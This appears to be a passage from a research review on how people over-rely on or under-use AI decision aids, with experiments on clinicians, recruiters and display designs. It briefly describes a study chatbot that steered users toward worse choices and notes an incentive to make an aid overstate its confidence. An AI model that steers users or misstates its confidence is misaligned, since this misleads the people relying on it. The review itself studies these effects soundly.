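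Building a separate system for each type of manager was expensive in 1983. Software can now change its display for each user at almost no cost, but this is useful only if someone knows which display suits which user.

Tailoring an interface to a person's traits requires stronger evidence than most studies of traits provide. Suppose cognitive forcing raises accuracy by eight points among people with a high need for cognition and by three points among the rest. The trait predicts who gains more, but both groups should get the same interface. The second group should get a different interface only if they did better with it. Even then, it would be unclear whether to suit a person's style or compensate for it. An intuitive manager may prefer a summary but make fewer mistakes if she has to look at the table.

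A trait also has to predict well enough to sort individuals. A correlation of .3 between a questionnaire score and the treatment effect would be respectable for a personality measure. With that correlation, if both followed bell curves, about 60 per cent of people with above-average scores would have an above-average effect, compared with 50 per cent by chance. An organisation that gave an aid only to people with above-average scores would therefore misplace about two people in five.

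Huber's conclusion therefore still holds for cognitive style, and the X-ray experiment extends it to several characteristics that seem much more relevant, including specialty and measured skill. But the best available predictor of how well someone will work with an aid is how well they have already worked with it, which is a reason to test users with the aid before relying on their job titles. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and found that performance relative to the algorithm in the first half correlated at .64 with performance in the second, after allowing for noise. By the same calculation, this correlation would place about 72 per cent of people correctly.

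## Why do people follow wrong advice and reject right advice?

Researchers explain people's failure to catch a program's mistakes by limited attention, a wish to save effort or mistaken beliefs. Suppose a pharmacist's program fails to warn her about a dangerous combination of drugs, and she hands over the medicines. She may have barely looked at the prescription because a customer was talking to her. She may have decided long ago that checking every prescription herself was not worth the time. Or she may have thought the program covered herbal remedies, which it does not. Each cause calls for a different solution, so reducing distractions at the counter would not help if she was wrong about what the program covers.

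The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey argued in 2010 that complacency and automation bias both depend on where people direct their attention. Someone with several things to do turns her attention away from whatever seems to be under control, including a program that is usually right. She may even look at evidence that the program is wrong without taking it in. If this is correct, we would expect people, including experts, to follow wrong advice more often when they are busy or hurried and after a long run of good advice.

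According to the saved-effort explanation, people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefits. They should therefore check more when a mistake would be serious or checking is easy, and less as the aid improves. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this explanation with mazes, and their results matched the predictions about the stakes and the ease of checking.

People may follow wrong advice because they overestimate the decision aid, and reject right advice because they overestimate themselves. In an experiment reported in *Aided decision processes in dynamic events* (2025), people watched a decision support system's output while a situation unfolded. They largely followed the rules that decision theory recommends, but they relied on their beliefs about the system's accuracy, which were sometimes wrong. If mistaken beliefs are the cause, reliable information about how accurate both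 the user and the aid have been should reduce both errors.

Organisations can encourage these mistakes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points to interfaces that give users no reason to pause and employers who treat a system as an authority, because both suggest that checking is unnecessary. The explanations also reinforce one another. For example, a pharmacist who stops checking to save time will rarely discover that her program is less reliable than she thinks.

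### When is it reasonable not to check?

Hardly anyone checks a calculator's long division, and nobody calls this a bias. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often the aid is wrong (e), how often a check turns a wrong decision into a right one (d), how often it turns a right decision into a wrong one (f), the harm of a wrong decision (H) and the cost of the check (c). Checking is worthwhile when:

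e × d × H > c + (1 − e) × f × H

Suppose the pharmacist's checks correct 60 per cent of the program's errors but also change 2 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. If the program is wrong 30 per cent of the time, she should check whenever preventing one wrong decision is worth the effort of more than six checks. If it is wrong 5 per cent of the time, preventing one has to be worth the effort of about 91 checks. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, she should not check even if checking takes no effort, because in every 1,000 cases she would correct six errors and introduce about 20.

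Checking a better aid less often can therefore be sensible. The pharmacist's policy is a bias if it rests on a false belief, for example that the program is wrong 1 per cent of the time when the true figure is 5 per cent. It is also a bias if she fails to check more carefully when a mistake could kill someone or when something on the prescription looks odd. A policy can also be reasonable for the user but bad for others, because checking takes the pharmacist's time while the patient is harmed by any mistake she misses.

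### Physicians who trusted meaningless labels

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice that an AI's classification was worthless. They recruited 241 self-described doctors through an online survey platform for two experiments about a fictitious disease, and analysed the answers of the 223 who passed the attention checks. Each participant saw 60 patients one at a time. A supposed AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

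In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label, so the best policy was to treat everyone. The physicians treated 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. The correct answer was 50 for both groups.

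Even a participant who kept a perfect tally saw too few patients to rule out that the labels meant something, although she should have begun to doubt them. A typical participant treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. In groups that small, chance alone produces a recovery-rate gap of at least 14 percentage points about a third of the time.

The participants' error in the second experiment, with 118 physicians, is harder to excuse. The drug had no effect, since 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. Participants still rated its effectiveness at 68 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47 for the others. They had seen about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients on average, which was enough to rule out an effect that large.

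The AI's labels explain the 20-point gap between the two groups of patients, but perhaps not the belief that the drug worked at all. Earlier research had found that people tend to believe a useless treatment works when most patients get better anyway, and no group in this experiment judged the drug without labels.

Distraction is an unlikely cause, because the participants had one simple decision to make at a time. Believing that this AI was especially reliable does not explain much either. In the first experiment, physicians who rated it as more reliable did not differ more in how they treated the two groups. Acting on the labels may have helped to preserve belief in them, since a physician who rarely treats "less sensitive" patients sees few of them recover on the drug. In both experiments, participants who treated more of these patients also rated the drug as more effective for them, though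 this correlation does not show which caused the other.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels may have been sensible. Medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and knowledge of real diseases didn't help with an invented one. Nobody told the doctors whether the AI had been tested. So the experiment is best read as evidence about doctors who have only an aid and a short run of outcomes to go on.

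### Pathologists with a working AI

*Stuck on Suggestions* reports an experiment with a real task and a real AI. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with the AI's estimates on screen. In each round they had unlimited time for half of the images and a ten-second countdown for the rest.

The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. But the AI's influence did slightly more harm than good around 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for treatment because a common genetic test needs at least that share of tumour cells to be dependable. In 67 of the 560 aided assessments, an expert crossed this threshold to the AI's side. The move was right 29 times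 and wrong 38 times.

The researchers report those 38 cases as a 7 per cent rate of automation bias. That is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. But some of the 38 changes may reflect the ordinary inconsistency that also appeared in the eardrum experiment, and a third round without AI would have shown how many.

Clinicians can be inconsistent enough to give up a correct diagnosis even when the advice supports it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians corrected 384 errors but gave up a correct diagnosis in 46 of 1,300 assessments after seeing the AI's advice. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with their first answer, so bad advice cannot have been the reason.

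The pathologists made 19 wrong reversals under the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make these more frequent. The errors in those cases were larger under the countdown, averaging 28 points compared with 19, but with so few cases and such variable errors, this could be chance. Time pressure had a clearer effect on reliance. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), the pathologists averaged .48 without the countdown and .54 with it. Limited attention and saved effort both predict this increase, so it does not help us choose between the two explanations.

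The researchers describe the pull towards the AI's estimate as anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have been shown. But giving the AI's estimate a weight of about a half is reasonable if it is independent and as good as the expert's own. The experts' movement towards the AI's poor estimates, though smaller, is better evidence of bias.

*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* reports a small experiment in which general practitioners received invented AI advice about skin lesions. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct treatment plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by almost six points. If agreeing with a wrong aid makes people more confident, they cannot rely on their own doubt to notice its mistakes.

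The doctors in that experiment and in those by Vinas and colleagues responded to advice that researchers had made up. The pathologists' AI was real, but about half of its estimates contained substantial errors, partly because most of the images came from collections other than the one it was trained on. All of these experiments show that people can be misled, but they give much less evidence about how often this happens with a system that has passed its tests.

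Chatbots might mislead people more, because fluent, confident prose can make advice seem better founded than it is. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The best-known trial, by Goh and colleagues, points towards underuse, since GPT-4 alone did far better than physicians who could consult it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those physicians took 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for physicians who could not consult it. Chance could explain that difference, so there is no sign that physicians with access to GPT-4 spent longer weighing its advice.

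### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Suppose a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and her errors are unrelated to the aid's. If the aid is also right 80 per cent of the time, each is right in half of their disagreements. If the aid is right 98 per cent of the time, she is right in only about one disagreement in thirteen. To catch one of the aid's rare errors, she has to trust her own judgment over the aid's, even though she is nearly always wrong when they disagree.

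Users learn little about an aid's errors from experience. An aid that is right 98 per cent of the time has a 67 per cent chance of getting its first 20 answers right, but one that is right only 90 per cent of the time still has a 12 per cent chance.

A more accurate aid can improve decisions even if its user checks it less carefully. Suppose an aid makes 10 errors in 100 cases and its user catches six, so four remain. Its replacement makes two errors, and the user, now less watchful, catches one in five. Each error is twice as likely to get through as before, but only 1.6 errors per 100 cases remain on average. Even if she caught none, only two would remain. But if the replacement made six errors and she stopped checking it, all six would get through, two more than with the original aid.

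People can also rely too little on a reliable aid. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people on detecting signals with and without an aid, and compared their results with what they could have achieved by making the best possible use of its advice. Everyone fell short, and the gap was largest for people with the most reliable aid and those with the hardest task. They had not increased their reliance enough to match the aid's quality or their own need for help.

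### The recruiter experiment

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a model in which a better aid leads to worse decisions because its user stops making an effort. Suppose a recruiter gains 100 points for a correct decision and can always find the right answer herself, but the effort takes away 20 points. With an aid that is right 75 per cent of the time, she expects 75 points if she accepts its advice and 80 if she makes the effort, so she makes the effort and is always right. With an aid that is right 85 per cent of the time, she does better to accept the advice, which raises her expected score from 80 to 85 points but lowers her accuracy from 100 to 85 per cent.

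To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and identify the candidates who were good at mathematics. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew the real test scores. Some recruiters worked alone, and others had an AI whose accuracy they knew. They practised with feedback on the first 12 applications, and only the remaining 32 counted. The figures below combine the results for recruiters without AI with the estimated effect of each system.

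| AI support | AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

The experiment became known for showing that recruiters with the stronger AI "fell asleep" and did worse than those with the weaker one. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the two groups were about equally accurate. The one-point gap could easily be due to chance (p = .52). A larger gap appears only in a second measure, which scored each decision from 1 to 10 and gave more credit for correct decisions made with confidence. On that scale the groups differed by about a fifth of a point, at the edge of statistical significance. Collins says Dell'Acqua had highlighted this measure in the plan he registered before the experiment, while the paper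 says he registered both.

Collins also notes that, besides stating each AI's accuracy, the instructions said that the stronger AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". The recruiters may have reacted to these words rather than to the quality of the AI. He expects that the difference in accuracy would not appear if the experiment were repeated, but he is more optimistic about the difference in time.

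Even the result for time does not quite match the paper's title. Recruiters with the stronger AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, and opened about as many of its sections. The weaker AI made recruiters spend ten seconds longer. Dell'Acqua also assumes in the model that effort leads to the right answer, but recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Dell'Acqua argues that the same tension would remain if effort only made the right answer more likely, but effort would then have to help enough to improve on the AI's advice.

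The most striking pattern in the table is under-reliance. Recruiters with the stronger AI would have been right 85 per cent of the time if they had accepted all its advice, but their interventions lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Recruiters with the perfect AI overruled it in about 15 per cent of cases, even though they had read that it was right more than 99 per cent of the time. Collins concludes that people should not be making simple predictions like these when such an AI is available. Real hiring is rarely that simple, since a recruiter may have information about the job or the candidate that the AI lacks.

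### How much weight should advice get?

Bayes' rule gives the exact amount by which evidence, including advice, should change an estimate. It works with odds. A 10 per cent chance of disease, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more common that evidence is among ill people than among healthy ones. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow that is three times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones. The odds become 3 to 9, or a 25 per cent chance. An AI then reports a result that is nine times as common among ill patients. If the AI relied on different evidence from hers, the odds become 27 to 9, or a 75 per cent chance.

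Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists with this benchmark in the chest X-ray experiment, where the AI made almost no difference to average accuracy. The radiologists departed from the benchmark by giving the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information, and by treating the two as independent although both came from the same image.

These two habits have opposite effects. A radiologist might give the AI's evidence half the weight it deserves and ignore any overlap with her own. She would then treat a ninefold result as threefold, because two threefold steps make a ninefold one. The table shows her estimate in three situations. In each, she starts from 10 per cent and has seen the shadow herself.

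| What the AI's result is based on | Correct estimate | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ninefold evidence, none of which she has seen | 75% | 50% |
| Her shadow, plus threefold evidence she has not seen | 50% | 50% |
| Her shadow and nothing else | 25% | 37% |

A person can rely too little on an AI that brings entirely new evidence and too much on one that repeats what she already knows, without changing how she uses it. When the AI's evidence partly overlaps with hers, her two mistakes can cancel out. Someone who looked only at her estimates would think she distrusted the AI in the first case and trusted it too much in the second.

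Correcting only one of these habits can make her estimates worse. If training persuaded her to give the AI full weight but she still ignored the overlap, her estimate in the middle case would rise from the correct 50 per cent to 75 per cent. Amin and colleagues analysed this double counting.

### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had seen a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it forecast better than a person. One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect but expect other people to make mistakes, so they lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same error.

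However, people do not always discount algorithms. *Stuck on Suggestions* collects measurements of how far people move from their first estimate towards advice. They typically move about 30 per cent of the way when the advice comes from another person. In one set of experiments they moved about 45 per cent of the way towards an algorithm's advice, and general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved 54 per cent. This is compatible with people discounting algorithms in other cases if they start out fairly willing to listen to an algorithm and turn against it once they have watched it fail.

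Even moving 45 per cent of the way from one's own estimate to the algorithm's can be too little. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the user, she should move most of the way. A person can therefore prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's and still make too little use of it.

Besides doubting the machine, people may reject its advice because they want to contribute to the decision. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an In-Mind magazine article on the psychology of decision aids, suggests that people feel this need strongly when they are legally and ethically responsible for the decision. Approving the AI's answer every time feels wrong to them, even when it would produce the best results. This could explain why recruiters overruled an AI they had been told was almost always right. The article ranks this need above the other causes but cites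 no experiment that isolates it, and the recruiters may not have believed the claim about the AI's accuracy.

### Which error is more common?

Under-reliance, or rejecting right advice, is the more common error across studies of people working with AI, according to a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), although the balance varies widely with context. In a medical experiment described in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, the physician was wrong and the AI was right in 359 cases. The final diagnosis was still wrong in 170 of them when the AI gave only its answer, and in 160 when it also gave an explanation. In the study of ear diseases, clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis 104 times and were right in only 33 of those cases.

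Whether people more often follow wrong advice or reject right advice depends partly on how often the aid is right. Suppose a user accepts 90 per cent of right advice and 70 per cent of wrong advice. Most people would call this a serious automation bias. Over 1,000 cases with an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time, she follows wrong advice 35 times and rejects right advice 95 times. With the same habits and an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time, she follows wrong advice 280 times and rejects right advice 60 times. Experiments that include many wrong suggestions will therefore make over-reliance look like the main problem, while a hospital with an accurate system may find that its staff more often reject right advice.

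Users' beliefs about their own accuracy also matter. Suppose a doctor is right 70 per cent of the time and the aid is right 80 per cent of the time, and she knows the aid's figure but not her own. If she thinks she is right 85 per cent of the time, she will overrule the aid whenever they disagree, even when it is right. If she thinks she is right 75 per cent of the time, she will always defer to the aid and follow all its wrong advice. Deferring is still better, because it raises her accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent.

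The situation affects whether people have knowledge or views of their own to weigh against the advice. The physicians in the fictitious-disease study had no relevant knowledge, so they deferred. Specialists working in their own field usually have a view, which they may have formed before the advice can influence them. In *Aided decision processes in dynamic events*, participants mostly made up their minds in the first stage of the task, and the system's output typically made them slower to decide. People are more likely to rely too much on advice when they cannot judge the case themselves, when checking is slow, or when someone else suffers the consequences of a mistake. They are more likely to rely on it too little when they are confident, have recently seen the aid fail, or feel that their job is to add something of their own.

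The same person can follow wrong advice and reject right advice from the same aid. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 prescriptions contain a dangerous combination of drugs, and a pharmacist's program flags eight of them along with 72 harmless prescriptions. Nine in ten warnings are false alarms, so she gets used to dismissing them and may dismiss a real one. When the program gives no warning, it is right 99.8 per cent of the time, so she stops checking those prescriptions herself and misses the two dangerous ones it did not flag.

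## Which ways of presenting advice work?

Suppose a bank adds a short explanation to every recommendation its loan officers see, and the officers then follow the recommendations more often. The explanations may have helped them recognise good advice, or may only have made all advice more convincing. To find out which, the bank has to measure separately how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. If the gap between the two rates has grown, the officers have become better at telling right advice from wrong.

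The table compares four displays for a user who is right 60 per cent of the time whenever she rejects advice.

| Invented figures | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Her accuracy if the aid is right 80% of the time | Her accuracy if it is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recommendation | 80% | 60% | 78% | 51% |
| More persuasive display | 90% | 70% | 80% | 49% |
| More off-putting display | 65% | 45% | 75% | 54% |
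| Display that improves discernment | 85% | 45% | 82% | 57% |

The persuasive display helps with a good aid and hurts with a poor one, while the off-putting display does the opposite. Both leave the gap at 20 points, and only the display that widens it helps with both the good aid and the poor one.

New ways of presenting advice often fail to help people judge when to rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Seven reported that a new design improved this, five reported that it made things worse, and six reported no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so they are a weak guide to how specialists would respond.

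### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing began in medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt snap judgments, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A decision aid can use cognitive forcing by making the user record an answer before seeing the advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. Users who have already formed a view can compare the advice with it.

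*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of different ways to present advice. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI named the right ingredient for 75 per cent of the meals and explained its suggested replacements. Some designs showed the suggestion at once, while the "forcing" designs showed it only after people had given their own answer, waited 30 seconds or clicked a button.

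| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 points but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Judging from the averages, people also followed right advice slightly less often, in about 67 per cent of cases instead of 72. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong advice therefore grew from about 8 points to 19, so they became better at telling the two apart. But right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so over 100 meals, forcing would add about five right answers where the AI was wrong and lose about four where it was right.

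Forcing would be harmful if the aid were more accurate and people kept the same habits. With an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, forcing would add about one right answer per 100 meals and lose almost five. It could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice did much more harm than missing right advice, as when a doctor might prescribe a dangerous drug.

Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited most from these designs but liked and trusted them less than the others. Their extra benefit was small when it came to choosing the ingredient. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their success by 21 percentage points and other people's by 17. The groups differed more on the complete decision, which included the replacement. Success rose from 2 to 11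 per cent among people with a high need for cognition and from 3 to about 6 per cent among the others, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

Later tests have been less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that steered them towards poor choices, such as a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price. People without any protection followed the chatbot's steering 71.7 per cent of the time. A warning shown as the steering happened cut this to 53.7 per cent. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0 per cent, which was not clearly different from either of the others. Each group had only about 30 people, so the written reply could still have a modest effect in either direction.

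The researchers counted compliance only with recommendations that steered people, so the warning may also have made users warier of good advice. They also cite an experiment on mental health emergencies by Vejandla and colleagues (2026), in which cognitive forcing failed to counter a biased AI. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give to chatbots, notes that cognitive forcing has even worsened automation bias in some research.

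People who answer before seeing the AI's answer can use their own doubts to decide whether to switch. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which a participant's first answer to a reasoning puzzle differed from the AI's. Participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8 per cent of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9 per cent of the time when they were most confident. Switching more often when in doubt is a good policy if people are less confident when they are wrong. The analysis covered only 27 participants, and the researchers had not planned it in advance.

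People can also start to defend an answer once they have recorded it. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when these matched their own judgment. A user who judges the aid by whether it agrees with her will reject its advice when she is wrong and it is right. This may be one reason the radiologists in the knee study, who answered before seeing the advice, so often kept a wrong answer when the aid was right.

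### Why explanations sometimes backfire

An explanation helps people catch errors if it contains something they can check. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) point out in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* that many common explanations do not. A saliency map colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the program, and Shapley values state how much each input contributed to a prediction. A coloured patch over the left lung shows where the program found its evidence, but the patch would look the same whether the shadow there was a tumour or a harmless scar. Solomon and colleagues therefore proposed a display meant to give physicians evidence they can verify.

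An explanation can make advice look well founded even when it gives people nothing to check. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues call this the "white-box paradox", in which making a system more transparent persuades people that its wrong advice is reliable. They also describe the opposite problem, in which people dismiss correct advice because its explanation is incoherent or irrelevant. *Who Does What?* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which chatbots' explanations led users to overestimate how accurate the answers were.

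Explanations work better on tasks where users can use them to find the error, as in the maze experiments. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which were meant to make people think by leaving some of the work to them, on tasks with networks and short texts. Full explanations reduced over-reliance more. On tasks like these, showing all the evidence seems better than hiding some of it to make users put in more effort.

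People can also have some ability to tell good advice from bad without any explanation. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* reports a pilot study of lending decisions with 121 online workers. Participants followed correct recommendations more often than incorrect ones even when the AI gave no explanation. To show that explanations improve this ability, an experiment therefore has to show that they widen the gap between the two rates, because some gap may already exist without them.

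Pooled results seem to favour explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved more on their unaided performance in experiments where the AI explained itself (p = .002). But in the experiments by Vered and colleagues, explanations did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it.

These findings are compatible because they measure different things. If an AI is usually more accurate than its users, making its advice more persuasive will increase their gain over working alone. In the invented example, the persuasive display raised accuracy from 78 to 80 per cent but also raised acceptance of wrong advice from 60 to 70 per cent. The pooled result is a reason to expect somewhat better decisions when a strong AI explains its advice, but it is not evidence that users notice more of its errors.

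Another feature of those experiments may also have produced the larger gains. Generative AI can give reasons in ordinary prose, and some of these may be easier to check than a coloured patch on an X-ray. However, *AutoAnalysis* did not separate explanations that users could check from those they could not.

### How sure is the aid about this case?

A confidence score lets users focus their checking on the cases where the aid is most likely to be wrong, but only if the aid is less confident when it is wrong. Fregosi and colleagues tested what happens when confidence is no lower for wrong answers. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a supposed AI's answer and its stated confidence (high, moderate or slight), and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles.

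On eight puzzles the confidence label was helpful, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. It rose by only two points on the seven puzzles where the label was misleading. The label on the other five showed moderate confidence.

Misleading labels did harm mainly by making people reject right advice. One index is above 1 if people keep a wrong answer more often than they switch to the AI's right one. It was 0.54 when the labels showed confidence in the AI's right answers and 6.29 when they did not. A similar index for giving up a right answer in favour of wrong advice rose from 0.14 to 0.46 with misleading labels. Most people who started with the right answer therefore still kept it.

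The 20-point gain is probably more than a real confidence score could achieve. On those eight puzzles, the label in effect revealed whether the advice was right. When a perfectly calibrated aid reports 90 per cent confidence, it is still wrong in one case out of ten, and users will tend to accept those errors. Every participant saw labels throughout, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done with the same advice and no labels. Participants rated the advice most useful when the AI was highly confident, at 2.48 out of 4, compared with 1.87 when it had low confidence. A developer seeking high ratings would therefore have a reason to make the system overstate its confidence.

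### Showing the record on similar cases

A display can show how often the aid was right in the past instead of showing the aid's confidence. Organisations commonly give one overall figure, such as "correct 80 per cent of the time". This may help a user decide how much to rely on the aid in general, but not which pieces of advice to doubt. A figure for cases similar to the current one can help with that. For example, a doctor might see that the aid has been right in 95 per cent of young patients with a cough but only 60 per cent of older patients with a history of lung disease.

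*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared these displays in an experiment with 272 American adults. Participants read facts about a person in California, such as age, education and weekly working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They did ten practice cases and then 40 that counted, and were told after each one whether they were right. All but one group of participants received advice from an AI that was right in 80 per cent of the cases. To produce the local figures, the researchers trained a second model to group the people being judged according to where the AI tended to fail. The display might then read "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%".

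They also deliberately made half of the AI's errors misleading, with the confidence score and the local figure both above 80 per cent. For the other errors, both were below 80 per cent. The table shows each group's accuracy and how its odds of accepting advice compared with those of people who saw the advice alone. For example, someone who accepts 80 per cent of correct advice has odds of 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 2.2 would raise these to almost 9 to 1, or about 90 per cent.

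| What people saw | Accuracy | Odds of accepting right advice | Odds of accepting an error with a low figure | Odds of accepting an error with a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Advice alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advice and overall accuracy | 79.6% | × 1.3 | × 1.4 | × 1.3 |
| Advice and confidence score | 82.5% | × 2.1 | × 0.6 | × 2.8 |
| Advice and record on similar cases | 81.5% | × 2.2 | × 0.6 | × 1.9 |

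The overall figure seems to have made all advice more persuasive, right or wrong, although chance could explain the increases for wrong advice. Both case-by-case figures helped people tell right advice from wrong. People accepted more right advice and rejected more of the errors that came with a low figure, but they also accepted more of the errors that came with a high one. A hospital could therefore lose much of the benefit if its aid often gives wrong advice with a high figure.

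Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, draw lessons for medicine from this experiment. They conclude that showing an aid's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, that showing its record on similar cases did, and that this record was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The table supports the first conclusion, but the last needs qualifying. People who saw the record on similar cases were more likely to accept confident errors than people who saw the advice alone. On these errors, they did better only than people who saw confidence scores, and that difference could be due to chance. Confidence scores also led to slightly higher accuracy overall.

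The gains in accuracy are uncertain too. Behzad and colleagues recruited the group without AI separately, so without random assignment it may have differed from the other groups. A fairer comparison is with people who saw only the advice. By my rough calculation from the published figures, the 3.5-point advantage of confidence scores over advice alone is borderline statistically significant, and the 2.5-point advantage of the local record could be due to chance. The evidence that people accepted more correct advice is much stronger.

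Local records also need enough past cases. If an aid is right 80 per cent of the time in some group of patients, its record over 20 such patients could easily range from about 60 to almost 100 per cent. Over 500 patients, it would probably be within four points of the true figure. A hospital that defines "similar" patients very narrowly will get figures that fit the patient better but are more affected by chance.

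### Support without a recommendation

Some designers avoid over-reliance by leaving out the recommendation. The user receives a fact, a warning sign or a comparison, and must decide what it implies. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions remained unbiased.

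A flag of this kind might state that a caller described a risk of violence, while a recommendation would be to send the police. The flag leaves the user to weigh that risk against everything else she knows. The finding matters because so many clinicians took part, but a good way of presenting advice must help people use accurate advice as well as protect them from bad advice. People would also have remained unbiased if they had ignored the flags, and then accurate flags would not have helped them.

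Offering a choice of answers is a weaker way to avoid giving a single recommendation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. The AI's first choice was right on 46 of them. Seeing both answers raised people's accuracy well above their unaided level on those 46 questions, but not on the other 76. The researchers interpreted this as over-reliance, because people often adopted the AI's wrong answers. However, advice normally helps more when it is right, and people did not clearly do worse on the other 76 questions than they would have unaided.

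In another condition, people answered smaller parts of each question and did not see the AI's answers directly. Their accuracy stayed close to their unaided level whether the AI would have been right or wrong, so this approach avoided the risk of wrong advice misleading them but lost most of the benefit of correct advice.

Complex decisions may have no single answer to recommend. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied sepsis treatment, in which doctors have to balance fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure and drugs that remove excess fluid. They designed eight kinds of cue, including unusual features of a case, what other doctors had done for similar patients, and the predicted risk under a plan the doctor selected. They interviewed six intensive-care teams and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while using the cues on difficult cases.

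Some cues helped the doctors resolve contradictions in the evidence or consider an alternative treatment, and others led them to prefer a particular plan. Doctors valued a cue most when it added to what they already knew and concerned a decision on which they had real discretion. The study is a good source of ideas about what to display, but it does not show that the cues improved treatment, and users' opinions have often been a poor guide to whether treatment improves.

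People may also differ in how well they can use evidence alone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier research showing that people with a high need for cognition benefit more than others from explanations without a recommendation. Someone who does not want to work through the evidence, or does not know how to, gets little from a display that shows only evidence.

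### Warnings, practice and feedback

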